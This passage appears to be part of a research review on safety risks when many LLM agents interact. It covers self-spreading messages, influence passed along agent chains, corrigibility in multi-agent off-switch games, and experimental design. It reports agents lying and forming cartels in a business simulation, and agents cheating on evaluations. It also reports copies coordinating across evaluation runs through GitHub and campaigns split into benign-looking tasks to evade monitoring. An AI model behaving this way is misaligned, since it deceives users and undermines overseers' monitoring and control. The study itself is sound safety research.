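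Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked for successful spread on Moltbook. They removed a large spam campaign from a collection of 1.4 million posts, then used keywords and a language model to search the remaining 700,000. They found about 2,000 posts, by about 400 authors, that tried to start something like a mind virus. In almost every case, a handful of accounts wrote most of the related posts, and the activity ended soon after those accounts stopped posting. A few other agents followed the instructions, but there was no sign that these agents had persuaded any others. The one partial exception was an invented religion. Activity around it lasted slightly longer, and some of that activity may have come from people who had heard about the religion elsewhere.

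As of August 2026, the evidence supports Anderson's view that this risk is easy to mitigate, at least for messages that openly ask agents to spread them. But the test agents started with almost empty contexts and short histories, and working agents with months of notes could be easier or harder to persuade. Anderson adds that the lab's messages may differ from those that would arise and spread among real agents.

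Another limitation of the warning is that it only tells agents to refuse requests to do something and pass it on. That fits the messages in the experiment very well, but the mistaken advice about broken tests contains no such request. A helpful agent might repeat the advice because it seems useful, much as unsafe practices passed between agents in *Agents of Chaos*.

### Transmission through hidden associations

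A message can also influence an agent's answers about a subject the message doesn't mention. In subliminal prompting, a model told to love a certain number becomes more likely to name a particular animal as its favourite, although the two have no obvious connection. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested whether this influence could pass along a chain of agents.

Researchers connected six copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and told the first to favour a number and spread its enthusiasm. Each agent wrote to the next. The researchers then asked each agent many times for its favourite animal. They tested ten numbers linked to each animal and ten random numbers as a control, with 20 conversations for each number. They discarded the few conversations in which an agent had named the animal.

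The control is needed because talking about any number can change the answers. By the sixth agent, the linked numbers had made "lion" 3.1 times as common as before the conversation, on average. Random numbers had also made it about 1.5 times as common, so "lion" was about twice as common with the linked numbers as with random ones. The table compares the linked numbers with the random ones for four of the ten animals. A value of 1 means no difference.

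| Animal | First agent | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Sixth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | 20.2 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Kangaroo | 5.6 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Penguin | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Elephant | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The effect was statistically significant for almost every animal in the first three agents, but for only three of the ten animals in the sixth. So the influence passed through agents that had received only ordinary messages, but it had mostly faded by the sixth. An influence that weakens at every step will die out in a long chain, though it could still matter if one agent writes directly to many others.

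The researchers also looked for an effect on truthfulness, using questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. This time they used three agents and compared numbers that had made a single agent more accurate with numbers that had made it less accurate. The average gap in accuracy was 1.0 percentage point for the first agent, 0.6 for the second and 0.4 for the third. These gaps were statistically significant but very small.

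A long conversation about an irrelevant number lowered the model's accuracy by more than 4 points, while the choice of number changed it by less than half a point. The model answered 78.7 per cent of the questions correctly with neutral instructions and no conversation. After the conversation, the third agent averaged 74.2 per cent with the favourable numbers and 73.8 per cent with the unfavourable ones.

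Anderson considers this kind of spread much harder to filter or monitor than an open appeal. A filter that searches for the animal's name would find nothing. But the agents discussed the number openly, and the first agent was trying to spread its enthusiasm, so a general warning about self-spreading ideas might have helped. Weckbecker and colleagues did not test such a warning. The associations also differ between models, so they would probably spread less well along a chain of different models. Their main experiments used only two small models, each in groups of identical copies.

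### Why safe agents might form an unsafe group

In the experiments on spread, the researchers corrupted one agent on purpose. A separate concern is that a group could be unsafe even if every member would be safe alone. The argument has four premises:

1. Developers judge whether an agent is safe mainly by training and testing it alone.
2. An agent's behaviour depends on its context, which in a group includes what other agents write.
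3. Other agents can also change the consequences of an agent's choices, or combine steps that look harmless separately.
4. Tests of a single agent do not cover these changes.

A group of agents may therefore be unsafe even if each agent passed its tests. This does not mean that groups are usually less safe than individual agents, and Yang and colleagues note that interaction can reduce risk as well as increase it. For example, the warned agents reduced risk by persuading carriers to delete their messages.

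The first premise is largely true at present. According to Anderson, the only tests of several agents together in system cards, the reports developers publish on how they tested a model, are some basic ones for Anthropic's Opus 5 and a business simulation called Vending-Bench Arena. In that simulation, Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training in business and in resisting hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8. Teaching agents to resist one another can therefore itself cause harm.

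Good evidence supports the second premise. In the coding experiment, five of the six agents began with ordinary instructions, and some took up a harmful goal only after another agent messaged them. Training can strengthen this tendency. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes training agents to work under an orchestrator was an important reason they deferred to other agents.

A case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 supports the third premise. A hacking group used Claude to divide a cyber-espionage campaign into tasks that looked benign, and other Claude agents carried them out. Monitoring that considered each task separately missed the campaign's purpose. The case shows that individual refusals are not enough to make a group safe, but because people supplied the harmful goal, it doesn't show that agents would develop one themselves.

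Anderson also cites a study by Shen and others, which found that organisations of AI agents often behaved more unethically than a single agent. The study used the same model in both cases, so the comparison is directly relevant to the conclusion.

### Two agents that would each wait for approval

An AI system is corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, for example by changing its goals or shutting it down, even when it has an incentive to resist. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) attributes this definition to Soares and colleagues.

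*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) shows why an agent that is uncertain about what people value might accept such control willingly. Suppose an agent thinks that an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to people and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the agent waits for a person who knows the true value, the person will allow the action only when it is good, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6.

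That reason weakens if the person makes mistakes. If the person decides correctly with probability *r*, waiting is worth 10*r* − 4, which is at least 2 only when *r* is 0.6 or more. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, proved a general version for an agent whose estimate of the value follows a bell curve. The agent is corrigible when

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

Here μ is the value the agent expects, σ measures its uncertainty, and β measures how error-prone it thinks the person is. The agent is more willing to wait when it is more uncertain, and less willing when it thinks the person is more error-prone.

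Agrawal and colleagues then asked whether two corrigible agents form a corrigible group. In an early version of their paper, they illustrated the problem with two agents, A and B, which belong to different countries and detect a threat to undersea cables. Each can act immediately, wait for approval or switch itself off. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B acts | B waits | B switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
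| A acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| A waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| A switches off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If B is off, A earns 5 by waiting for approval and 4 by acting without it, so it waits. The same holds for B if A is off, so each agent is corrigible alone. When both are running, there are two Nash equilibria. If both wait, each earns 6 and neither can gain by acting instead. If both act, each earns only 3, but an agent that waited while the other acted would earn 2. Each may therefore act without approval because it expects the other to do so.

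Under Agrawal and colleagues' strict definition, a group is corrigible only if every agent does at least as well by waiting in every equilibrium, so a single equilibrium where this doesn't hold disqualifies the group. Let *q* be the chance that B acts rather than waits. A expects 4 − *q* from acting and 6 − 4*q* from waiting, so it will act only if *q* is above 2/3. If each agent thinks the other will probably wait, both will wait. But messages that make them more suspicious of each other could convince each that the other is more than 2/3 likely to act, and both would then act.

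The rivalry between countries makes the example easy to follow, but in the main analysis both agents and the person receive the same payoff. If the value of both actions together is the sum of their separate values, two individually corrigible agents always form a corrigible group. Agrawal and colleagues call this result "knife-edge" because the guarantee can fail when the actions affect each other, as when two software repairs each work alone but conflict when combined. The proofs concern idealised agents that calculate expected payoffs. They rule out a general guarantee, but they do not show how often language-model agents would fail in this way.

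### Were the agents already misbehaving?

Sceptics can reply that the agents in real incidents were not safe to begin with, so the group merely contained many badly behaved agents. Anderson acknowledges that the agents in the Hugging Face attack would have been unlikely to find the shared record unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for those evaluations and was using models that refused fewer cyber requests.

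Yang and colleagues suggest testing such claims by removing the contact between agents and seeing what changes. The invented figures below show the three main possibilities.

| Misbehaviour without contact | Misbehaviour with contact | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | The agents brought the problem with them |
| 10% | 40% | Contact made an existing problem worse |
| 0% | 15% | Contact created the problem |

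This test cannot cover everything, because some harms, such as collusion, have no meaning for an agent on its own.

The published evidence that Anderson describes includes no such comparison for the Hugging Face agents. Some agents gave their peers' actions as a reason to continue, and some used knowledge others had shared. Both facts suggest that contact made an existing problem worse, though the agents' stated reasons are weak evidence. The sceptics are right that the incident does not show safe agents becoming unsafe together. The study of AI organisations and the proofs about corrigibility are better evidence for that claim.

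Even if misbehaviour starts only with agents that would misbehave alone, testing agents one at a time can understate the harm. Suppose 1,000 agents work on a task and 1 per cent of them would misbehave alone. Without contact, about ten will do so. If each misbehaving agent, including those who join later, leads an average of 0.6 others to join, the total rises to about 25. If the average is 1.2, the number keeps growing until too few susceptible agents are left to sustain the growth. Testing the agents individually would have found only the original 1 per cent.

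## Research questions about interacting agents, and methods for answering them

Developers can't test every group their agents might join. Ten models can form 2,002 different groups of five if a group can include the same model more than once, and that is before anyone varies the instructions, tools or rules. Researchers would save a great deal of work if they could test agents one at a time and predict from the results how a group would behave.

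### Predicting a group from its members

Learning in context makes this prediction hard, because a test of one agent in one context shows only a small part of what it may do after reading what other agents write.

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, made such a prediction for a very simple decision. Their 1,000 agents, all copies of a small Mistral model, belonged to a social network and decided whether to share a political post. The prompt told each agent how many accounts it followed and how many of them supported the post. An agent that declined was asked again whenever more of those accounts supported it.

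The researchers asked the model the same question 200 times for each combination of total contacts and contacts who had shared the post. If 2 of 10 contacts had shared a post, the model shared it at most 1 per cent of the time. If 20 of 100 had, it shared it 20 to 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post. The fraction was the same in both cases, so the number of contacts also mattered.

Let *f*(m, k) be the chance that an agent shares the post at the moment when *m* of its *k* contacts have done so. The chance that it has shared by then, counting its earlier opportunities, is

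F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k))

For example, if the chances on the first three occasions are 10, 20 and 30 per cent, the combined chance is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50 per cent. Using these measurements, Baumann and Starnini closely predicted how far each post spread in the full simulation and how many agents had to share it initially for it to spread widely.

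The predictions failed when they used a response averaged over agents with different numbers of contacts. On a network where most agents had three to five contacts and one had 155, the averaged response implied that a tiny number of initial sharers could spread a post to half the network, but in the simulation it took 6 to 15 per cent of the agents. For one post on a sparser network, averaging caused the opposite error and missed a cascade that reached most of the agents, so no fixed correction would repair both errors.

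These agents had no memory, so the researchers could test them in every situation they might face. With ten contacts, there are only 11 such situations, one for each possible number of sharers from 0 to 10. An agent that remembered the counts from five rounds could have any of 11⁵, or 161,051, histories, and testing each one 200 times would take about 32 million queries. For agents that learn in context, researchers first have to find out which parts of the history affect the agents' behavior.

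Better predictions of individual agents may not improve predictions of the group much. Suppose a forecaster overestimates half the agents' chances of agreeing with a statement by 10 percentage points and underestimates the other half's by 10. These errors cancel, so the forecast of the group's average is exact. A second forecaster who overestimates every agent's chance by 5 points is closer for each agent but overestimates the group's average by 5 points. Errors can also build up when forecasting several rounds ahead, because the forecast for each later round has to use earlier predictions as input.

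In *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, Itkin (2026) looked for this gap in 9,455 recorded runs in which 32 agents revised their opinions. Knowing the opinions of an agent's neighbours improved predictions of its next opinion in all 16 settings. Overall, it also improved forecasts of the group on new questions, but the benefit varied between settings. In a later test with agents built on Qwen, adding past opinions improved forecasts that started after three observed rounds, but a very simple model fitted to those rounds did better than a more detailed one that used the network.

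### Prior knowledge and social setting

Psychologists have long debated whether people's behaviour comes mainly from stable traits or from their circumstances. Ferrarotti and colleagues propose studying both together in LLM agents, where the "person" is the knowledge and habits that training put into the weights and the "situation" is the context, including what other agents do. Their main evidence is the collective bias in the naming game, which a researcher who tested the agents only individually would have missed.

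Ferrarotti and colleagues discuss three opposing views. One comes from La Malfa and colleagues, who would rather use established principles to build agents with proper social training than develop a new framework. Ferrarotti and colleagues reply that researchers will need to know how agents influence one another regardless of how developers train them. That is true, but it doesn't show that the established principles are inadequate.

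According to the second view, models trained on similar data to satisfy similar preferences will all behave alike. One objection is that identical agents can still reach different outcomes, depending on their starting conditions and which agents they interact with. Results from the naming game support both sides. Claude groups settled on different letters, whereas Llama 3 groups always chose M over Q. "Alike" can mean that the members of a group become similar during a run or that separate runs reach the same outcome, and only the second would make the outcome predictable. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) can distinguish the two because it uses three independent runs, each with three copies of a model interacting for 200 rounds without a task.

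The third view is that agents still fail at simple tasks and groups often do worse than single agents, so a theory of their collective behaviour is premature. Ferrarotti and colleagues answer that companies are already deploying such groups and that failures are useful data. They also expect the mechanisms to stay relevant as agents improve. In Anthropic's hidden-profile test, however, groups of its strongest model did far better than groups of its other models, so findings about weak agents may soon be outdated.

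### Crossing models with settings

An experiment can separate the effects of the model and the setting by testing every model in every setting. Suppose ten copies of a model share a service that can handle five requests at once, and researchers measure the percentage of rounds without an overload. They test models A and B, with and without a shared message board, using 20 groups for each combination. The numbers below are invented.

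| | No messages | Message board | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 80 | 60 |
| Model B | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Average | 45 | 65 | 55 |

Each result is the sum of four parts:

result = overall average + model effect + setting effect + interaction

For model A with the board, the overall average is 55, the model effect is 60 − 55 = 5, and the setting effect is 65 − 55 = 10. These add up to 70, but the actual result is 80, so the interaction is 10. The board raised A's result by 40 points and did not change B's, so it would be wrong to conclude from the averages that message boards help.

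*MedicalHarness* (2026) applies the same breakdown to single agents on medical tasks, treating the harness as the setting. Differences between its five models accounted for 57.5 per cent of the variation in scores on average, and for 36 to 73 per cent in individual test environments. These shares depend on which models are included. With only the three main models, in one of the four environments, changing the harness affected scores more than changing the model did.

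Experiments on groups also need to control for the amount of text, because agents that talk for 30 rounds accumulate a lot of it. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, gave each of eight copies of Qwen3-122B one of two private briefs about a budget. In some runs the copies then discussed the budget in pairs, and in others each wrote about it alone, with the same number of model calls. Before and after, every copy took a ten-question personality test unrelated to the budget. The table shows the total change in the test's five trait scores.

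| Condition | Community grants | Workforce budget |
|---|---|---|
| Brief only | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Brief and writing alone | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Brief and conversation | 1.68 | 1.63 |

Conversation clearly produced more change than the brief alone. But about three-quarters of that increase also occurred when the agents wrote alone, and the difference between writing and conversation was not statistically significant. Without the writing condition, the researchers could easily have attributed the whole increase to other agents.

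To find out whether a group's behavior can be predicted from its members, researchers could test the members alone, publish predictions for the groups, and only then run the groups, including some with new models and settings. The predictions should beat a simple guess, such as the average result from earlier groups. Developers could test models and settings separately if the interactions between them are consistently small, but will have to test the combinations they plan to use if the interactions are large.

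### Theory built for agents that change their weights

Multi-agent reinforcement learning mostly deals with agents whose weights change gradually. Its proofs about what these agents converge to may not hold for agents that learn in context, whose behavior can change after a single message.

A 2024 research agenda for the safety of language models listed further differences: LLM agents have no explicit objective function, they share many human biases, and their size makes the usual training methods expensive. The older field had developed remedies for social dilemmas, such as contracts, payments between agents, punishment and shaping, but it was unclear which would work for LLM agents. The table compares four questions from that time with later evidence.

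| Question in 2024 | Evidence since | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Can methods for training cooperation work on language models? | Advantage alignment led small LLMs to reciprocate, though some runs failed | Whether it works on the largest models |
| Can one LLM agent shape another? | A shaper exploited a co-player that was updating its weights | Whether shaping works through context alone |
| Do different "personalities" make copies less alike? | Short personal descriptions helped only a little | The effect of long, different histories |
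| Will LLM agents collude? | Sellers kept prices high in some markets, even without messages | Which markets and models are most at risk |

The 2024 agenda assumed that experience with other agents would make up only a small part of a model's training, but that share may be growing. Anderson notes that developers now train agents to work as helpers under an orchestrator, and he expects more complex training to follow. If developers reward each agent for its apparent contribution to a group, agents can gain by claiming credit or hiding their work from the others. Older theory about incentives applies directly to this kind of training because the rewards change the agents' weights.

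Ferrarotti and colleagues review reinforcement learning experiments in which agents with no built-in tendency to imitate learned to copy an expert when its behaviour gave them useful information. The same may already be true of LLM agents. That would fit the contrast between the agents on the German wikis, which copied notes that could help them pass a test, and those on Moltbook, though the two cases differ in many other ways.

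A more direct test would repeat the shaping experiment with Gemma 2 2B, using one co-player that updates its weights, as before, and another that keeps its weights fixed and reads the full history of the games. If the shaper exploited both in the same way, theory about shaping would apply to learning in context as well. Deleting the history halfway through would show how long the learning lasts. The co-player with fixed weights should return to its opening behaviour, while the one that updates its weights should continue to cooperate to its own disadvantage.

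### Finding causes when agents affect one another

An experiment usually compares agents that received a treatment with agents that did not. This works if each agent's result depends only on its own treatment. Statisticians use the term "interference" for cases where one agent's treatment changes another's result.

Suppose a company tells agent A to test its code on unusual dates and gives agent B no such instruction. A publishes its tests, B reads and copies them, and both make fewer errors. Comparing A with B would show little benefit from the instruction, even though it helped both.

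Without interference, agent *i* has two possible results, *Y*ᵢ(0) if untreated and *Y*ᵢ(1) if treated. With interference, its result is *Y*ᵢ(*z*₁, *z*₂, …, *z*ₙ), where each *z* is 1 for a treated agent and 0 for an untreated one. In a group of ten, an untreated agent could have 2⁹, or 512, different results, depending on which of the others are treated.

Interference can also make a useless treatment look effective. Suppose 100 agents compete for 50 places in a queue, and a researcher tells half of them to apply early. If 35 of the treated agents and 15 of the others get a place, the success rates are 70 and 30 per cent. But telling everyone to apply early would leave the overall rate at 50 per cent, because there are still only 50 places.

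The remedy is to randomise whole groups. In the coding example, the company could set up separate copies of the project, each with its own team of agents, and randomly choose which teams get the instruction. In some teams, it could also give the instruction to only half the agents. The invented error rates below show what each comparison would measure.

| Share of the team treated | Errors by treated agents | Errors by untreated agents |
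|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20% |
| Half | 10% | 12% |
| All | 8% | – |

Within the half-treated teams, the error rates of treated and untreated agents differ by only 2 points. But the untreated agents on those teams had an error rate 8 points lower than agents on teams with no treatment, which is the effect of having treated colleagues. If the company plans to instruct every agent, the relevant figure is the 12-point difference between fully treated and untreated teams.

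This design needs many groups, because agents that share a history don't provide independent evidence. If ρ is the correlation between the results of agents in the same group of *n*, the group contains as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent agents. In the experiments of Zheng and colleagues, the divisor reached 1.91, so eight agents could provide only as much information as about four independent ones. They recommend treating each run as a single observation.

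Experiments with few groups have little power. There are only 20 ways to divide six groups into three treated and three untreated, so even the most extreme difference has a two-sided p-value of 0.10 in an exact test. With four groups on each side, there are 70 ways, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.03.

The groups also have to actually be separate. Anderson reports that, in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other evaluation runs. Some used GitHub accounts that other agents had created. It would therefore have been wrong to count those runs as independent.

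Researchers can't give each group its own copy of a public platform, but they can divide the network into clusters with few links between them and randomly assign each cluster to a condition. Members near the edge of a cluster may still have contact with agents under the other condition, so *Journey to the Centre of Cluster* (2026) uses members in the interior. Experimenters also may not know which participants are people and which are AI systems, as was the case on Moltbook. *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human-AI Systems* (2026) is about this problem.

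Researchers can rerun agents, a great advantage over studying people. Ferrarotti and colleagues suggest changing prompts and replaying interactions to estimate what would otherwise have happened. To find out whether a message caused an agent to delete a file, a researcher could restore the agents' saved contexts, remove the message, and run the agents again from that point. Because sampling is random, the researcher would need many replays with the message and many without it. Researchers could use the same method to compare the Hugging Face attack with and without contact between agents, a comparison that is still missing.

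Without replays, researchers have to look for patterns in the logs. Ferrarotti and colleagues propose measures such as transfer entropy, which is how much one agent's past reduces uncertainty about another's next step, beyond what the other's own past does. Such measures can identify possible routes of influence but cannot prove them. If agent A reads a news page an hour before agent B does, A's behaviour will help predict B's even if the two never interact.

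### From closed tests to open use

An agent in a laboratory test usually has a short history and a fixed task. Once deployed, it may have months of notes and meet agents that nobody chose for it. Because its behaviour depends so much on context, laboratory results may not hold after deployment.

Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025) argue in *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate* that most simulations cannot represent real societies because they use preset tasks, closed environments and narrow measures of success. They want simulations in which the agents and the environment keep changing each other, and agents can revise their roles and develop new norms. They think researchers should encourage unpredictable behaviour.

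Their criticism is fair, but an open-ended simulation is not necessarily more realistic, because it may develop differently from the real system. It is also harder to repeat, which makes causes harder to find. Open-ended simulations are probably better for discovering new kinds of behaviour, and closed ones for testing explanations of it.

A simulation that resembles the real system may still mispredict the effects of a change. For example, simulated and deployed agents might both make errors in 10 per cent of tasks, but a new warning might halve the rate in the simulation and do nothing in deployment. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes this point about simulated participants in social science. A good check would be to predict the effect of a rule in simulation, introduce the rule in randomly chosen deployed groups, and compare the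 predicted effect with the measured one.

A live test can also rank models differently from a laboratory test because users adapt. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Hannah Li, 2026) gives an example with two models that draft emails. Both produce a usable draft for 90 per cent of routine requests. For difficult requests, the new model succeeds 70 per cent of the time and the old one 30 per cent, so the new model does at least as well on any fixed set of requests.

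But the new model's routine drafts are also more often excellent, and users who receive an excellent draft try something difficult next. Of 90 users who continue, 80 bring the new model a difficult request, compared with 10 for the old one. The success rate in the second round is therefore 72.2 per cent for the new model and 83.3 per cent for the old. A company that looked only at this rate would keep the old model, even though it is worse. Hannah Li studied human users, but agents that give harder work to a reliable partner would create the same problem. Reporting results separately for routine and difficult requests would reveal it.

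Developers have only begun to test groups of agents. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* that developers routinely measure what individual models can do, but that competent agents, each serving its own user, can together produce a bad result for everyone. Few group tests had appeared in system cards by late August 2026, and all the monitoring Anderson knows of follows one agent's actions at a time.

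Anthropic's August experiments covered far more, but only with its own models. A more realistic programme would include other companies' models, agents with long memories, and agents that join or leave partway through. Researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems have developed diagrams that could help decide what to test. According to Help Net Security's *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning*, the diagrams trace how signals and feedback pass between agents, and the researchers applied them to a power grid and a welfare system. To check whether such a programme works, developers could record its predictions before a release and compare them with what happens over the following months.

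### Institutions for agents

An institution here is a set of rules outside the agents that determines who may take part, what they can see and what follows from their actions. Changing the rules may be easier than changing every agent. For example, three agents that reason alike may all request the only free place on a server. If the rules make them decide in turn and let them see earlier requests, the second and third will know the place is taken.

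*Artificial Institutions* (2026) reports an experiment in which rules of this kind changed collective outcomes even though the agents' preferences, payoff instructions and identities stayed the same. It recommends that researchers report a simulation's rules as carefully as the model and the prompt. The rules are part of the setting in the crossed experiment, so researchers can test them the same way.

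The table compares four proposals using evidence from experiments and platforms already described.

| Institution | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Possible drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | One person poses as many participants | About 17,000 accounts were behind Moltbook's claimed 1.5 million agents | Agents may treat known partners worse |
| Reputation | Agents exploit partners they won't meet again | With reputations visible, giving grew in three of five Claude runs but in none with GPT-4o | Agents can abandon a bad name |
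| Market rules | Sellers keep prices high | Unequal access to past prices cut the excess from 22 to 7 per cent | Sellers may find other ways to coordinate |
| Payment for sharing | Agents withhold information | A small bonus helped models that had withheld it | Separate owners must agree who pays |

The evidence on identity shows that the problem exists, but it doesn't show that verification would solve it. Every donor in the reputation runs could see reputations, so the result shows that this information was not enough for some models, but not how much it helped the others. The market result comes from a comparison, but the sellers were all built on a single model.

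Some of these institutions may also work against each other. Reputation depends on lasting names, because a bad reputation will do little to restrain an agent that can freely open a new account. But verified identities could remove the uncertainty about partners that helped the networks of Weis and colleagues to cooperate. Researchers could test this trade-off by randomly assigning whole markets to permanent names, replaceable names or no names, and measuring how often agents in each market keep their agreements.
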